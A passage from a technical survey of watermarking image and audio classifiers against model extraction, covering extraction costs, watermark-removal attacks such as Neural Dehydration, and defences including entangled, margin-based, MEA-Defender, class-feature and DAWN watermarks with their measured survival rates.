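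An attacker who has no photographs can also train on generated images, as long as they know the names of the classes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, prompted a commercial-style text-to-image model with "a photo of a" followed by each class name. They trained a surrogate on the pictures, then sent some of them to the source model and continued training the surrogate on the hard labels it returned.

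| Dataset | Queries | Source accuracy | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 150,000 | 79.9% | 60.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 200,000 | 64.6% | 46.0% |

Most of the accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from the image generator. The surrogate reached 80.6% before it received any answers from the source model, and 5,000 queries added about one point. With 200,000 queries it reached 87.9%, about six points below the source model. On CIFAR-100 the source model contributed more, since the surrogate started at 45.5%.

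These experiments measured accuracy, not whether watermarks survived. A surrogate that learns mainly from an image generator has little exposure to the source model, so it seems unlikely to learn that model's triggers. The attack by Truong and colleagues, by contrast, rewards the generator for finding inputs on which the two models differ, and triggers are such inputs. It could therefore transfer a watermark that ordinary queries would miss, as unrelated photographs apparently did in the Knockoff Nets tests on CIFAR-10.

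### Computing time

Lukas and colleagues ran each attack on a single Tesla P100 graphics processor. Training an unmarked model from scratch took about one hour for CIFAR-10 and 100 hours for ImageNet. Transfer learning took about 24 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 23 hours on ImageNet. The other extraction methods took considerably longer. Knockoff Nets was the slowest because its transfer set, 1.7 million photographs, was larger than either training set.

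They rented the processors at $0.43 an hour, so training an ImageNet model cost $43 and transfer learning about $10. They conclude that the price of computing is unlikely to deter anyone. Adi and colleagues' security proof, by contrast, depends on the attacker having limited computing time.

Transfer learning needed less than a quarter of the full training time. This doesn't contradict that proof, because the attacker starts with a network that somebody else has already trained, and the proof doesn't account for that earlier training. Pretrained networks are easy to get, since many websites offer them for download.

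The $43 also understates what the model cost its owner. It covers one successful training run, but not collecting and labelling the images or earlier failed attempts. An attacker hopes to avoid these extra costs.

### A worked budget

An attacker pays for images, answers and computing. If each of $N$ images costs $c$ to obtain and $q$ to send to the source model, and computing costs $C$, the total is

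$$\text{cost of extraction} = N(c+q) + C$$

The honest alternative is to have people label $M$ images at a price of $\ell$ each and train on those labels:

$$\text{cost of labelling} = M(c+\ell) + C$$

For an attack on ImageNet, $N$ is 500,000. Computing for transfer learning cost about $10, so the queries cost more than the computing if the service charges over two cents per thousand images. Suppose that the service charges $1 per thousand images and that people charge five cents per label. These prices are invented, and the example ignores the cost of obtaining the images for now.

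| Route | Answers needed | Cost of answers | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, transfer learning on the source model's answers | 500,000 | $500 | $10 |
| ImageNet, transfer learning on human labels | 500,000 | $25,000 | $10 |
| CIFAR-10, transfer learning on the source model's answers | 5,000 | $5 | $0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, human labels for the whole training set | 50,000 | $2,500 | $0.43 |
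| CIFAR-10, data-free extraction | 20 million | $20,000 | not measured |

Queries make up most of the cost of extraction in this example. If a processor cost ten times as much per hour, the computing for the ImageNet attack would cost about $100, a fifth of what the queries cost. Smooth retraining, which Lukas and colleagues ran with three altered copies of each image, would triple the query bill to $1,500.

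A query here costs a fiftieth as much as a human label, so extraction is cheaper than labelling the same number of images. Human labels would be cheaper only if they worked with fewer than a fiftieth of the images, which for ImageNet is 10,000, or ten per class. The strongest pretrained networks apparently need only about that many. An attacker could use one of these networks and get 10,000 labels from the watermarked model for $10, instead of paying $500 for human ones. But when human labels cost only $500, there is much less reason to steal a model and risk a dispute over its watermark.

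Extraction saves little money when images are expensive. If each image costs a dollar, the ImageNet attack costs about $500,500 and training a model honestly costs $525,000, a saving of less than 5%. Truong and colleagues warn about this situation, in which a good substitute dataset may cost nearly as much as starting from scratch. Extraction saves the most money when images are plentiful and labels are expensive, for example when only specialists can provide them.

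Data-free extraction looks like poor value, since it costs eight times as much as labelling all of CIFAR-10 by hand. It makes more sense when the attacker can't get suitable images, or owns the device the model runs on and can query it for free. Attacks on language models need far fewer queries than data-free extraction. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, uses a pool of 100,000 queries.

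### When the thief has the parameters

A thief who already holds the source model's parameters can remove a behavioural watermark with much less data. Neural Dehydration, an attack by Lu and colleagues, first reconstructs images that the marked model associates strongly with each class. Some of these images resemble the owner's triggers. The attack then trains the model further so that it stops giving the owner's labels to the trigger-like images but keeps its accuracy on the task.

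Lu and colleagues tested this on ten behavioural watermarks, including Adi, Jia, Content, Noise and Frontier Stitching. The attack removed all ten using 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, 2% of the training set. The researchers counted a removal as successful if the model kept at least 90% of its original accuracy, a looser rule than the five-point limit. Eight of the ten removals would also meet the five-point limit. Adi is one of the two that would not, because removing it lowered accuracy by 7.9 points.

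Unrelated data hindered this attack less than they hindered extraction. With 2,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-100, it removed nine of the ten watermarks, all except Adi. Without any images, it removed the five watermarks whose triggers share a single label, and accuracy fell by at most 5.5 points. In those cases the thief can use some of the reconstructed images in place of real training data.

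The gap between extraction and modifying the stolen model is widest when data are scarce. With 1,000 images, ordinary extraction produced surrogates with an accuracy below 49%, while the models treated by Neural Dehydration kept 88–93%. A new surrogate has to learn the whole task from the thief's data, whereas the modified model starts with everything the source model has learned, and the thief needs data only to repair some damage.

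Lu and colleagues tested the attack on datasets with at most 100 classes, and the main computation grows with the number of classes because each one needs its own reconstructed images. More data did not always help the attack, which removed the Frontier Stitching watermark with 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set but narrowly failed to remove it with a third. The study does not cover watermarks in the parameters.

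Lu and colleagues list extraction as one way an attacker might obtain a model to apply the removal method to. If a watermark survives extraction, an attacker with only black-box access could therefore try to remove it from the surrogate with another thousand images. Lu and colleagues tested the method only on source models, so it is not yet known how well it works on a surrogate that learned the watermark from a source model's outputs.

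## Can a watermark be tied to the task so that the surrogate learns it too?

Ordinary extraction removes a watermark when the attacker's queries reveal nothing about it. Since 2020, several research groups have tried to prevent this by training the source model to recognise watermark inputs through the same features as ordinary inputs. A surrogate that learns those features for the task should learn the watermark too.

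Tying a watermark to the task is difficult because benign models learn the task too. In the two-input example, the owner could choose $(1,0)$ as the trigger instead of $(0,1)$. Every surrogate would then answer 2, as the source model does. But 2 is also the right answer for the task, so a benign model would give it as well. A useful watermark has to follow from the source model's answers to the attacker's queries and still differ from what benign models do.

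The source model must therefore answer some of those queries differently from a benign model. If all its answers were the same, the surrogate would be no different from a copy of a benign model. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (Karim, Feigl et al., 2026) expresses the same principle: a copy inherits a watermark only through the output it imitates. Slightly different probabilities may be enough with soft labels, but with hard labels the most probable class has to change for some queries, and an accurate model will usually then get those queries wrong. These watermarks should therefore survive better when the attacker trains on soft labels, and should somewhat reduce the source model's accuracy.

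### Sharing the hidden layers

*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) began with a small network for handwritten digits, which was given a conventional watermark, a white square in the corner of the image. Images with the square activated fewer of the network's 32 hidden units than ordinary digits did, and different ones. The network had roughly split into one part for the task and one for the watermark, and an attacker's queries reach only the task part.

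Their own scheme, which Lukas and colleagues tested under the name Jia, trains the network to use the same units for the task and the watermark. The owner picks a source class and a target class that look different, adds a small pattern to images of the source class, and trains the model to give them the target label. The owner places the pattern where changing the image most affects its overlap with the target class. The pattern must not turn one class into the other. A bar across the top of a handwritten 1, for instance, would be a bad trigger for the target class 7, because an unmarked model might also classify the image as a 7. The owner can also adjust the marked images slightly to make an unmarked model less likely to give them the target label.

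The soft nearest neighbour loss measures how far two groups of inputs overlap inside the network. Here the groups are the triggers and the ordinary images of the target class. If $h_i$ is the representation of input $i$ at one layer and $g_i$ is its group, the loss is

$$\text{SNNL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\ g_j=g_i} e^{-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\lVert h_i-h_k\rVert^2/T}}$$

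Each exponential is close to one for a near neighbour and close to zero for a distant one, and the temperature $T$ sets how quickly it falls with distance. The fraction is therefore the share of an input's neighbourhood that belongs to its own group. With two triggers and two target images, if each pair is close together and far from the other pair, each input's only near neighbour is from its own group, so the fraction is almost 1 and the loss is almost 0. If all four lie at the same point, only one of each input's three equally near neighbours is from its own group, so the fraction is $1/3$ and the loss is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

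A high value thus means that the groups overlap, which is what the owner wants. Jia and colleagues subtract the measure, summed over the layers, from the ordinary cross-entropy:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} - \kappa \sum_{l} \text{SNNL}_l$$

The weight $\kappa$ sets how much overlap counts relative to accuracy. Training alternates between several batches of ordinary data, using only the cross-entropy, and one batch of triggers mixed with target-class images, using the full loss.

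In the test of the scheme, the attacker had the source model's architecture and training images, but not the labels. The success rates below are reported after subtracting the rate at which unmarked models give the target label.

| Dataset | Source accuracy, conventional watermark | Source accuracy, entangled | Source success rate, entangled | Surrogate success rate, conventional | Surrogate success rate, entangled |
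|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.0% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 0.3% | 65.7% |
| Clothing | 90.5% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 9.0% | 58.1% |
| Clothing, with a ResNet | 91.6% | 88.3% | 94.2% | 5.7% | 24.6% |
| Spoken words | 98.1% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 3.6% | 41.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.8% | 85.4% | 25.7% | 7.8% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.1% | 53.9% | 67.9% | 8.3% | 21.6% |

On average, the surrogates kept 38% of the entangled triggers and 6% of the conventional ones. Even at the lowest figure, 18.7%, the owner can identify a copy with 95% confidence in just under 100 queries. Entanglement lowered accuracy by an average of 0.81 points, measured against a conventionally watermarked model rather than an unmarked one.

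The CIFAR-10 result is weak mainly because the source model never learned the watermark well. Jia and colleagues attribute such problems to the design of ResNets, which pass each block's input directly to its output. They argue that triggers and ordinary images often share few features, so forcing them to overlap in a ResNet can make the network confuse the source and target classes. For the ResNets they therefore used triggers from other datasets, such as images of house numbers for CIFAR-10, which harmed accuracy less.

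The method assumes that the attacker copies the architecture, and it can fail when the attacker doesn't. Lv, Ma and colleagues (2024) extracted an entangled CIFAR-10 model into a GoogLeNet, an older network design, in *MEA-Defender*, and the watermark's success rate was 3.4%. Lukas and colleagues also removed the watermark on CIFAR-10 by changing the architecture, but not on ImageNet. The loss acts on the source model's hidden layers, while the surrogate learns only from the outputs, so a network with different layers may reproduce those outputs without the same overlap in its hidden layers.

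### A margin around each trigger

A trigger can also be an unaltered photograph. In *Margin-based Neural Network Watermarking*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) set aside 100 CIFAR-10 images and gave each a random wrong label, so a frog might be labelled a truck. A source model trained on these labels in the usual way learned all 100, but its surrogate reproduced none. Random guessing would have reproduced more, because the surrogate correctly recognises the frog.

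In the usual training, the wrong label is an isolated exception close to the boundary between two classes. Kim and colleagues enlarge the exception. For each trigger $x$ with the owner's label $y'$, training first looks for the small change $\delta$ that makes that label least likely. It then teaches the model to give the label anyway:

$$L_{\text{wat}} = \frac{1}{|D_q|}\sum_{(x,y')\in D_q}\ \max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y'\big)$$

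$D_q$ is the trigger set, $f$ is the source model, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy. Each pixel value can change by at most $\varepsilon$, which is 5 on a scale of 255. The owner adds this term to the ordinary loss.

The enlarged region is still tiny, so an attacker is unlikely to send an image from inside it. Kim and colleagues explain the transfer by how the model's hidden layers represent the trigger. To keep labelling the frog "truck" after any small change to the image, the model has to represent it much as it represents real trucks. A surrogate that learns the source model's answers for trucks then tends to label the frog "truck" too. They illustrated this with synthetic data, in which the trigger moved from the edge of its new class towards the middle.

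In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker queried the source model with its own training images. The source model was 87.8% accurate and matched all 100 triggers.

| Extraction | Surrogate accuracy | Triggers matched |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 91.2% | 82% |
| Hard labels | 91.9% | 51% |
| Soft labels combined with true labels | 93.1% | 73% |
| Soft labels, different architecture | 86.0% | 32% |
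| Soft labels, house numbers as queries | 64.0% | 72% |

Unmarked models matched none of the triggers, so even matching 32% is strong evidence of copying. As expected, hard labels transferred much less of the watermark than soft labels, but 51% still remained.

The first three surrogates were more accurate than the source model. The margin had lowered the source model's accuracy by 5.3 points from the 93.1% reached by a conventionally watermarked network, and the attacker recovered most or all of that loss. The source model probably still labelled its own training images well, and those labels were enough to train a better network. An attacker without the owner's images might not have this advantage.

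Kim and colleagues also trained a surrogate on altered queries, choosing for each query the small change that most affected the source model's answer. This surrogate was a more exact copy and kept more of the watermark. It matched 98% of the triggers and had an accuracy of 84.9%.

### Triggers made from two classes

Lv and colleagues build each trigger from two ordinary images. In their CIFAR-10 example, the owner combines an automobile with an aeroplane and labels the result "bird". By default, the scheme crops one image and pastes it onto the other at a position and size that the owner keeps secret. Both images come from the task, so a surrogate that performs the task must have learned the features of both. A benign model has not learned the combination or its label.

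Similar inputs are not enough if the source model's outputs set the triggers apart. The watermark loss therefore has two parts, with weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$:

$$L_{\text{wm}} = \beta_1\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x_w)\,\|\,f(x_a)\big) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x_w)\,\|\,f(x_b)\big)\big] + \beta_2\,\ell\big(f(x_w),\,y_t\big)$$

The bracketed expression pulls the model's output for a trigger $x_w$ towards its outputs for ordinary automobiles $x_a$ and aeroplanes $x_b$. The last term trains the model to give the trigger the target label $y_t$, "bird".

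These aims conflict. Suppose the model gives an automobile the probabilities 0.98 for "automobile" and 0.01 each for "aeroplane" and "bird", and gives an aeroplane the same probabilities with "automobile" and "aeroplane" swapped. The output that minimises the bracket is about 0.48 "automobile", 0.48 "aeroplane" and 0.05 "bird", which is useless as a watermark. Training could reduce the conflict by also slightly raising the probability of "bird" for ordinary automobiles and aeroplanes. This shift would appear in soft labels but not in hard ones. Lv and colleagues did not look for it, but it would fit their results.

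A third term, the evasion loss, trains the model to give other combinations of automobiles and aeroplanes one of their true labels. It reduced the share of these combinations that the source model classified as birds from 52%, which might have let an attacker discover the watermark by experiment, to 5%. An algorithm adjusts the weights of all the terms during training, because fixed weights did not balance them well.

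The source models gave the target label on all their triggers. When the attacker used soft labels, the surrogates' success rates were well above the 30% that Lv and colleagues require as proof:

- On CIFAR-10, three extraction methods left 84–98% of the watermark in place, with surrogates less than a point below the source model's accuracy of 81.8%.
- Plain distillation left 59% on a face recognition task with 1,283 people, 73% on news texts and 68% on spoken commands.
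- With three network designs in every pairing of source and surrogate, 55–76% survived.

In an ablation, the researchers switched off parts of the loss to separate the effect of the triggers from that of the outputs. With composite triggers and the target label alone, the source model matched 81% of the triggers and its surrogate matched 27%. Adding the bracketed term raised these figures to 100% and 76%. The source model's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 81.1%.

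Lv and colleagues acknowledge that the watermark does not survive extraction with hard labels. They defend the omission by arguing that hard labels generally produce worse copies. That is true when queries are scarce, but with the whole CIFAR-10 training set, Kim and colleagues' hard-label surrogate was slightly more accurate than the soft-label one. An attacker who receives full probabilities can also keep only the most probable class, so the owner can't prevent hard-label extraction by having the service return probabilities.

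### A class that does not exist

In their basic forms, the three schemes described so far take an image from one class and give it a different label. Xiao and colleagues regard this as a weakness because it creates a boundary between the original images and the marked ones that an attacker can try to move. Their class-feature watermark avoids this by using images from outside the task.

For CIFAR-10, the owner invents a class by giving the same label to 150 images from ten CIFAR-100 classes that CIFAR-10 lacks. A benign model should spread such varied images over several labels. However, it might put them all in one class by accident if they are very unfamiliar, so the owner makes a claim only if the invented class is close enough to the task's own data by a statistical measure.

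The source model first learns the task and the invented class together. A second round of training then adds two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{keep}} - \lambda_1\sum_{l}\left|\frac{s_l\cdot r_l}{\lVert s_l\rVert\,\lVert r_l\rVert}\right| + \lambda_2\,\frac{1}{N_w^2}\sum_{i,j}\big|(h_j-h_i)\,V\big|$$

The first part, $L_{\text{keep}}$, preserves the model's answers on ordinary images and the owner's label on the watermark images. The second part increases the entanglement between the two kinds, using the average representations $s_l$ and $r_l$ from the earlier definition. It sums over a range of layers, while the definition takes the lowest layer's value.

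The third part keeps the invented class compact. $h_i$ is the representation of watermark image $i$ in the last hidden layer, $N_w$ is the number of watermark images, and the columns of $V$ are the main directions in which the representations of ordinary images vary. Xiao and colleagues calculate that extraction distorts the invented class mainly along these directions. If the representations of the watermark images lie close together along them, they should move as a group. The calculation treats the surrogate as a slightly changed version of the source model, which is doubtful for a network trained from random parameters, so experiments are needed to test whether the term works.

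Verification uses this grouping. After tampering, many of the watermark images may move together to one other label, which the owner can predict. The owner counts matches with either label. This makes detection easier but also raises the number of chance matches, since two labels out of ten count instead of one. The combined rates were as follows:

| Task | Accuracy, unmarked | Accuracy, marked | Combined rate, benign model | Combined rate, two extraction methods |
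|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 93.3% | 12.0% | 94.0%, 88.0% |
| CIFAR-100 images in 20 broad classes | 81.6% | 81.3% | 6.7% | 85.3%, 81.3% |
| Ten ImageNet classes (ImageNette) | 88.1% | 85.4% | 11.4% | 86.7%, 83.3% |
| Encyclopedia texts | 98.2% | 98.0% | 15.4% | 97.3%, 94.3% |
| Spoken commands | 97.4% | 97.0% | 8.7% | 95.0%, 94.0% |

As intended, the compactness term reduced the spread of the watermark images in the CIFAR-10 surrogate, to a third of what it was with the entanglement term alone. The ordinary success rate hardly changed, at 91% with both terms and 92% with entanglement alone. The compactness term's main benefit should therefore appear when somebody later tampers with the surrogate.

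The attackers' choice of queries may have helped the watermark survive. On CIFAR-10 they sent 25,000 images but had only 2,500 from the task itself, so at least nine in ten were other photographs from ImageNet. None of those photographs came from the classes in the watermark, but unrelated photographs apparently helped a watermark survive in Lukas and colleagues' Knockoff Nets tests. The unrelated queries can't be the whole explanation, since a margin-based watermark fell to chance level in the same kind of test.

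### Newer schemes and retests of the older ones

*DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, late 2025) extends these ideas. It builds each trigger from images of four classes, chosen to represent the whole range of the task, with each image shrunk to fill a quarter of the trigger. An extra loss pulls inputs with the same label together and pushes inputs with different labels apart. The owner then extracts a practice surrogate and keeps only the triggers that the surrogate gives the watermark label and a benign model does not. When an attacker copied a CIFAR-10 model with Knockoff Nets, 98.8% of the watermark survived with soft labels and 74.7% with hard labels.

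These surrogates were poor copies, with accuracies of 75.9% and 67.0%, compared with 85.6% for the source model. The practice surrogate contributed relatively little. In the soft-label test, composite triggers alone gave a success rate of 82%, the extra loss raised it to 95%, and choosing the best triggers added the last four points.

*ComMark* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a trigger that covers the whole image and is hard to see. It removes fine detail from images, as JPEG compression does, and trains the model to give them one target label. Training also includes images that have been cropped, blurred or compressed in other ways, so that ordinary processing neither removes the watermark nor sets it off. A similarity loss groups inputs with the same label. After distillation on CIFAR-10, 94.5% of the watermark survived with soft labels and 84.6% with hard ones.

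The surrogates in those two tests were only 62.7% and 45.7% accurate, compared with 88.1% for the source model, so neither attack would count as successful. A high watermark success rate on a bad surrogate can also be misleading. One of the *ComMark* surrogates for traffic signs recognised under 5% of the signs and gave the owner's label on every trigger, as would a broken network that gave that label for every input.

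Both papers also tested older schemes, as did Xiao and colleagues. For CIFAR-10 surrogates, the table compares some of the success rates they measured with those the schemes' designers reported. The *DeepTracer* column gives results for Knockoff Nets with soft labels.

| Scheme | Designers' tests | Xiao and colleagues | *DeepTracer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled | 19% | 99% | 13% |
| Margin-based | 82% with soft labels | 10% | 22% |
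| MEA-Defender | 84–98% with soft labels | 99% | 92% |

Only the MEA-Defender figures agree well. The entangled source model in Xiao and colleagues' test had learned nearly all its triggers, while the one in the *DeepTracer* test had learned only 19% of them, so much of the variation in survival probably comes from how well each team embedded the watermark. For the margin-based scheme, the source models had learned every trigger in all three tests, so the difference must arise during extraction. Of the three attackers, only the designers' used the owner's training images.

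Results on CIFAR-100 are less consistent even for MEA-Defender. With Knockoff Nets and soft labels, its success rate was 0% in *DeepTracer* and 99% in *ComMark*, although the two papers share a first author. The surrogates in both tests were only about 21% accurate.

### What the overlap costs

Several designers found that a more durable watermark made the source model less accurate. Jia and colleagues trained many models with randomly chosen settings and found durable watermarks harder to achieve as test accuracy rose. Kim and colleagues found that larger margins left more triggers intact in the surrogate but lowered the source model's accuracy. In Lv and colleagues' ablation, the term that nearly tripled the surrogate's success rate lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

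The way in which the owner creates the overlap matters as well. On the class-feature watermark, Xiao and colleagues compared their cosine term with the soft nearest neighbour loss:

| Added training term | Entanglement | Source accuracy | Surrogate's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 93.7% | 57% |
| Soft nearest neighbour loss | 0.85 | 90.1% | 73% |
| Cosine similarity of the averages | 0.92 | 93.3% | 92% |

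The cosine term produced more overlap and better survival than the nearest neighbour loss, and it reduced task performance only about a ninth as much. It only pushes the average watermark image to resemble the average ordinary image, while the nearest neighbour loss acts on individual images and may disturb the task more.

Trigger labels that contradict the task also seem to lower accuracy. Kim and colleagues consider some trade-off inevitable in their scheme because the trigger labels conflict with what the model learns from ordinary images. The source model's accuracy fell to 79.3% when the triggers were blends of two images and to 44.8% when they were blends of five. The invented class conflicts less with the task, since a CIFAR-10 classifier has no correct label for a picture of something outside its ten classes.

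How large the cost is depends heavily on who measured it. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

| Scheme | Measured by | Comparison model | Marked model | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled | Jia and colleagues | 85.8% | 85.4% | −0.4 |
| Entangled | Xiao and colleagues | 93.6% | 92.0% | −1.6 |
| Entangled | *DeepTracer* | 85.1% | 81.0% | −4.1 |
| Margin-based | Kim and colleagues | 93.1% | 87.8% | −5.3 |
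| Margin-based | Xiao and colleagues | 93.6% | 73.8% | −19.8 |
| Margin-based | *DeepTracer* | 82.3% | 86.0% | +3.7 |
| Margin-based | *ComMark* | 89.8% | 87.8% | −2.0 |
| MEA-Defender | Xiao and colleagues | 93.6% | 85.9% | −7.6 |
| MEA-Defender | *DeepTracer* | 84.3% | 83.4% | −0.8 |
| MEA-Defender | *ComMark* | 89.8% | 88.9% | −0.9 |

Jia et al. and Kim et al. used conventionally watermarked models for comparison, and the other studies used unmarked ones. The newer schemes' designers report changes of −0.3 points for class-feature watermarks, +0.3 for DeepTracer and −1.7 for ComMark.

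Xiao and colleagues write that MEA-Defender and the margin-based scheme each lower accuracy by more than ten points. Their CIFAR-10 figures support this only for the margin-based scheme, but on ImageNette it is true of both. There, the unmarked model reached 88.1%, and accuracy was 13.8 points lower with MEA-Defender and 12.1 points lower with the margin-based scheme. Entangled watermarks lowered it by 1.7 points.

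They blame the margin-based result on a conflict with data augmentation, the standard practice of training on randomly flipped, shifted or otherwise altered copies of each image. There is some evidence for this, since the marked model's accuracy rose from 73.8% to 82.5% when they continued training it with augmentation. But this training was part of an attack that also removed the watermark, so the two effects can't be separated. The improvement also recovered less than half of the 19.8 points lost.

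The other three teams' margin-based models all reached 86–88% accuracy, so the scheme evidently doesn't force accuracy down to 74%. Xiao and colleagues used 10 triggers where the designers had used 100, but fewer wrong labels should have made the task easier. Most of the 19.8-point loss therefore probably comes from the training settings in that one test, whether or not augmentation was the main problem. The designers' own loss of 5.3 points is a more plausible estimate for a well-trained network.

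Xiao and colleagues attribute MEA-Defender's drop in accuracy to its complex loss function, which is plausible because the function's terms conflict. But the measured drop also depends on how accurate the unmarked comparison model is. Xiao and colleagues and *ComMark* both used an 18-layer ResNet, but one study measured a drop of 0.9 points and the other 7.6, because their marked models differed by three points and their unmarked ones by almost four. A poorly trained unmarked model can hide much of the accuracy lost to a watermark. The 3.7-point gain in *DeepTracer*'s test of the margin-based scheme has a similar explanation, since the unmarked model there was about three points less accurate than most of the other unmarked models in the same study.

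A watermark may also make the source model easier to fool, which accuracy on ordinary test images would not show. *Reliable Model Watermarking* (2024) argues that every watermark based on mislabelled triggers creates a shortcut in the source model, a simple cue that leads to the owner's label regardless of the rest of the image. Attackers can search for such cues, and they fool these models far more often than unmarked ones.

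## Can the owner mark the answers instead of the model?

An attacker who copies a model by querying it trains the surrogate on the answers the service returns. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) leaves the source model unmarked and falsifies a small share of its answers, so the attacker embeds the watermark in the surrogate by training on them.

Unlike ordinary triggers, DAWN's are some of the attacker's own queries, so their false labels become part of the surrogate's training data. A large network can memorise arbitrary labels, so it usually learns the false ones too.

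### How DAWN picks its triggers

DAWN runs between the source model and the customer. For every input it computes a keyed hash, a string of 256 bits that looks random but is always the same for the same input and secret key. It reads the first 128 bits as a number $h$ and falsifies the answer if

$$h < r \cdot 2^{128}$$

where $r$ is the share of queries to alter. The other 128 bits determine how it shuffles the highest class probabilities, which puts a wrong class on top. A customer who repeats a query gets the same false answer again, even from a different account.

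Changing a single pixel changes the hash completely, so an attacker could send slightly different versions of each image and discard any image whose versions got conflicting answers. To prevent this, DAWN can hash a summary of the image instead. For the summary, Szyller and colleagues recorded whether each value in a middle layer of the source model was above or below its median on the training data. Near-duplicates usually have the same summary and so get the same treatment. The researchers tested this on 10,000 handwritten digits, 121 of which had false answers, using ten slightly altered copies of each. Copies of those 121 had the same summary and predicted class as the original in 74–93% of cases, depending on the size of the change. The researchers did not use this safeguard in their main experiments.

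### Proving that a surrogate is a copy

The owner keeps a separate trigger set for each customer. To test a suspect model, a trusted judge sends it one customer's triggers and counts how often it repeats the false label. In the standard setting, a match on more than half the triggers counts as proof of copying and shows whose account supplied the answers. The owner must publish cryptographic commitments to the source model and the trigger sets beforehand, much as in the scheme of Adi and colleagues.

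If an unrelated model guesses evenly among $K$ classes, its chance of matching at least $k$ of $n$ triggers is

$$P = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} \left(\frac{1}{K}\right)^{j} \left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{n-j}$$

Szyller and colleagues wanted the risk of a false accusation to stay below $2^{-64}$ even after the judge checked a million customers. They calculated that this takes 109 triggers for a model with ten classes, 47 for 43 classes and 27 for 256 classes. Known extraction attacks on their six source models used between about 25,000 and 160,000 queries. To get enough triggers from that many queries, the service has to falsify between 0.027% and 0.426% of its answers, which lowers its accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

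Suppose an attacker sends 50,000 queries to a model with ten classes, and the service falsifies 0.5% of the answers:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| False labels the attacker receives | about 250 (standard deviation 16) |
| Matches by an unrelated model that guesses | about 25 (standard deviation 4.7) |
| Matches needed under the "half" rule | 125 |
| Chance that guessing reaches 125 | below $10^{-56}$ |

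If the queries come from the task's own data, an accurate unrelated model should match even fewer than 25 of the owner's labels, because most of its answers are right and nearly all of those labels are wrong.

Szyller and colleagues ran almost this experiment, giving false labels to 250 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A 34-layer ResNet learned 98% of the false labels and reached 89% test accuracy. A smaller network learned 73% of them. Training it with dropout, which randomly switches off units and makes memorising harder, reduced this to 25%, with almost the same test accuracy.

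That 25% is about 62 triggers, too few for the "half" rule but far more than guessing would produce. Szyller and colleagues suggest accepting a match on a fifth of the triggers in such cases, here 50. That is reasonable if the owner already suspects a particular customer, since guessing would reach 50 only about once in a million tests. But an owner who checked a million customers' trigger sets against one unrelated model should expect roughly one false match.

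### Copying the copy

The first surrogate repeats the false labels it has memorised, but it doesn't falsify answers to new queries. An attacker can therefore use it to label a fresh set of images and train a second surrogate on those labels. Szyller and colleagues call this double extraction. They tested it with Knockoff Nets, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs for each round:

| Source model's task | Source accuracy | First surrogate's accuracy | Triggers matched | Second surrogate's accuracy | Triggers matched |
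|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 98.4% | 97.7% | 100% | 97.3% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 88.4% | 100% | 84.9% | 11.9% |
| 256 kinds of object | 74.6% | 72.0% | 93.5% | 71.0% | 9.7% |

Another table in the same paper gives 72.5% instead of 100% for the first traffic-sign surrogate, which would still be enough to identify it.

In a variant of the attack, the researchers continued training the first surrogate instead of starting a new one. Across both versions and all six source models, the final models kept between 3% and 23% of the watermark, so all of them passed as clean under the "half" rule. When the attacker had plenty of photographs, the final models were 1 to 10 points less accurate than the source model. When the attacker had few real images and generated most of the queries from them, the loss was 35 to 62 points, which made the copies useless.

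On CIFAR-10, the second surrogate matched about as many triggers as random guessing would. The traffic-sign result is less clear because the surrogate matched 17.6% of about 50 triggers, or nine, while guessing among 43 classes would match about one. A lower threshold might still have exposed that copy. However, the triggers were unrelated photographs, and a benign model may assign most of them to a few signs, so the owner would first have to measure how many triggers real benign models match by chance.

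An attacker can also discard some of the answers at random. In the example with 250 false labels, discarding 60% of the answers would leave about 100 triggers in the training set, again too few for the "half" rule but four times the chance level. Szyller and colleagues consider this attack unrealistic because the attacker's main difficulty is getting enough data.

### Averaging out the false answers

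Smooth retraining, in which Lukas and colleagues averaged the answers to several variations of each image, such as different crops, relies on false answers being rare. If each variation had an independent 0.5% chance of a false answer, the chance that at least two out of three were false would be

$$3r^2 - 2r^3 \approx 0.0075\%$$

Among 50,000 images, that is about four instead of 250.

DAWN's safeguard for near-duplicates should prevent this, because it repeats the false answer across variations of an image. But smooth retraining removed the watermark on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even though Lukas and colleagues used a false-answer rate of 1–2%, well above the rate proposed for DAWN. Cropping an image probably changes its internal summary more than the slight alterations in the test on digits did.

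On ImageNet, where a single match in 100 identifies a copy, even the surrogate from ordinary retraining wasn't identified as one, so it must have learned none of the false labels. Lukas and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps a network trained on more than a million images in 1,000 classes never fits them all, and isolated errors are the hardest to fit.

### Changing the probabilities but not the class

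In *DynaMarks*, Chakraborty, Xing and colleagues (2022) object that false answers can be unacceptable in applications such as malware detection and cancer diagnosis. They add that DAWN needs a server that records the queries, which the owner doesn't have if the model runs on the customer's device. Their scheme changes the probabilities in the answer but not the predicted class.

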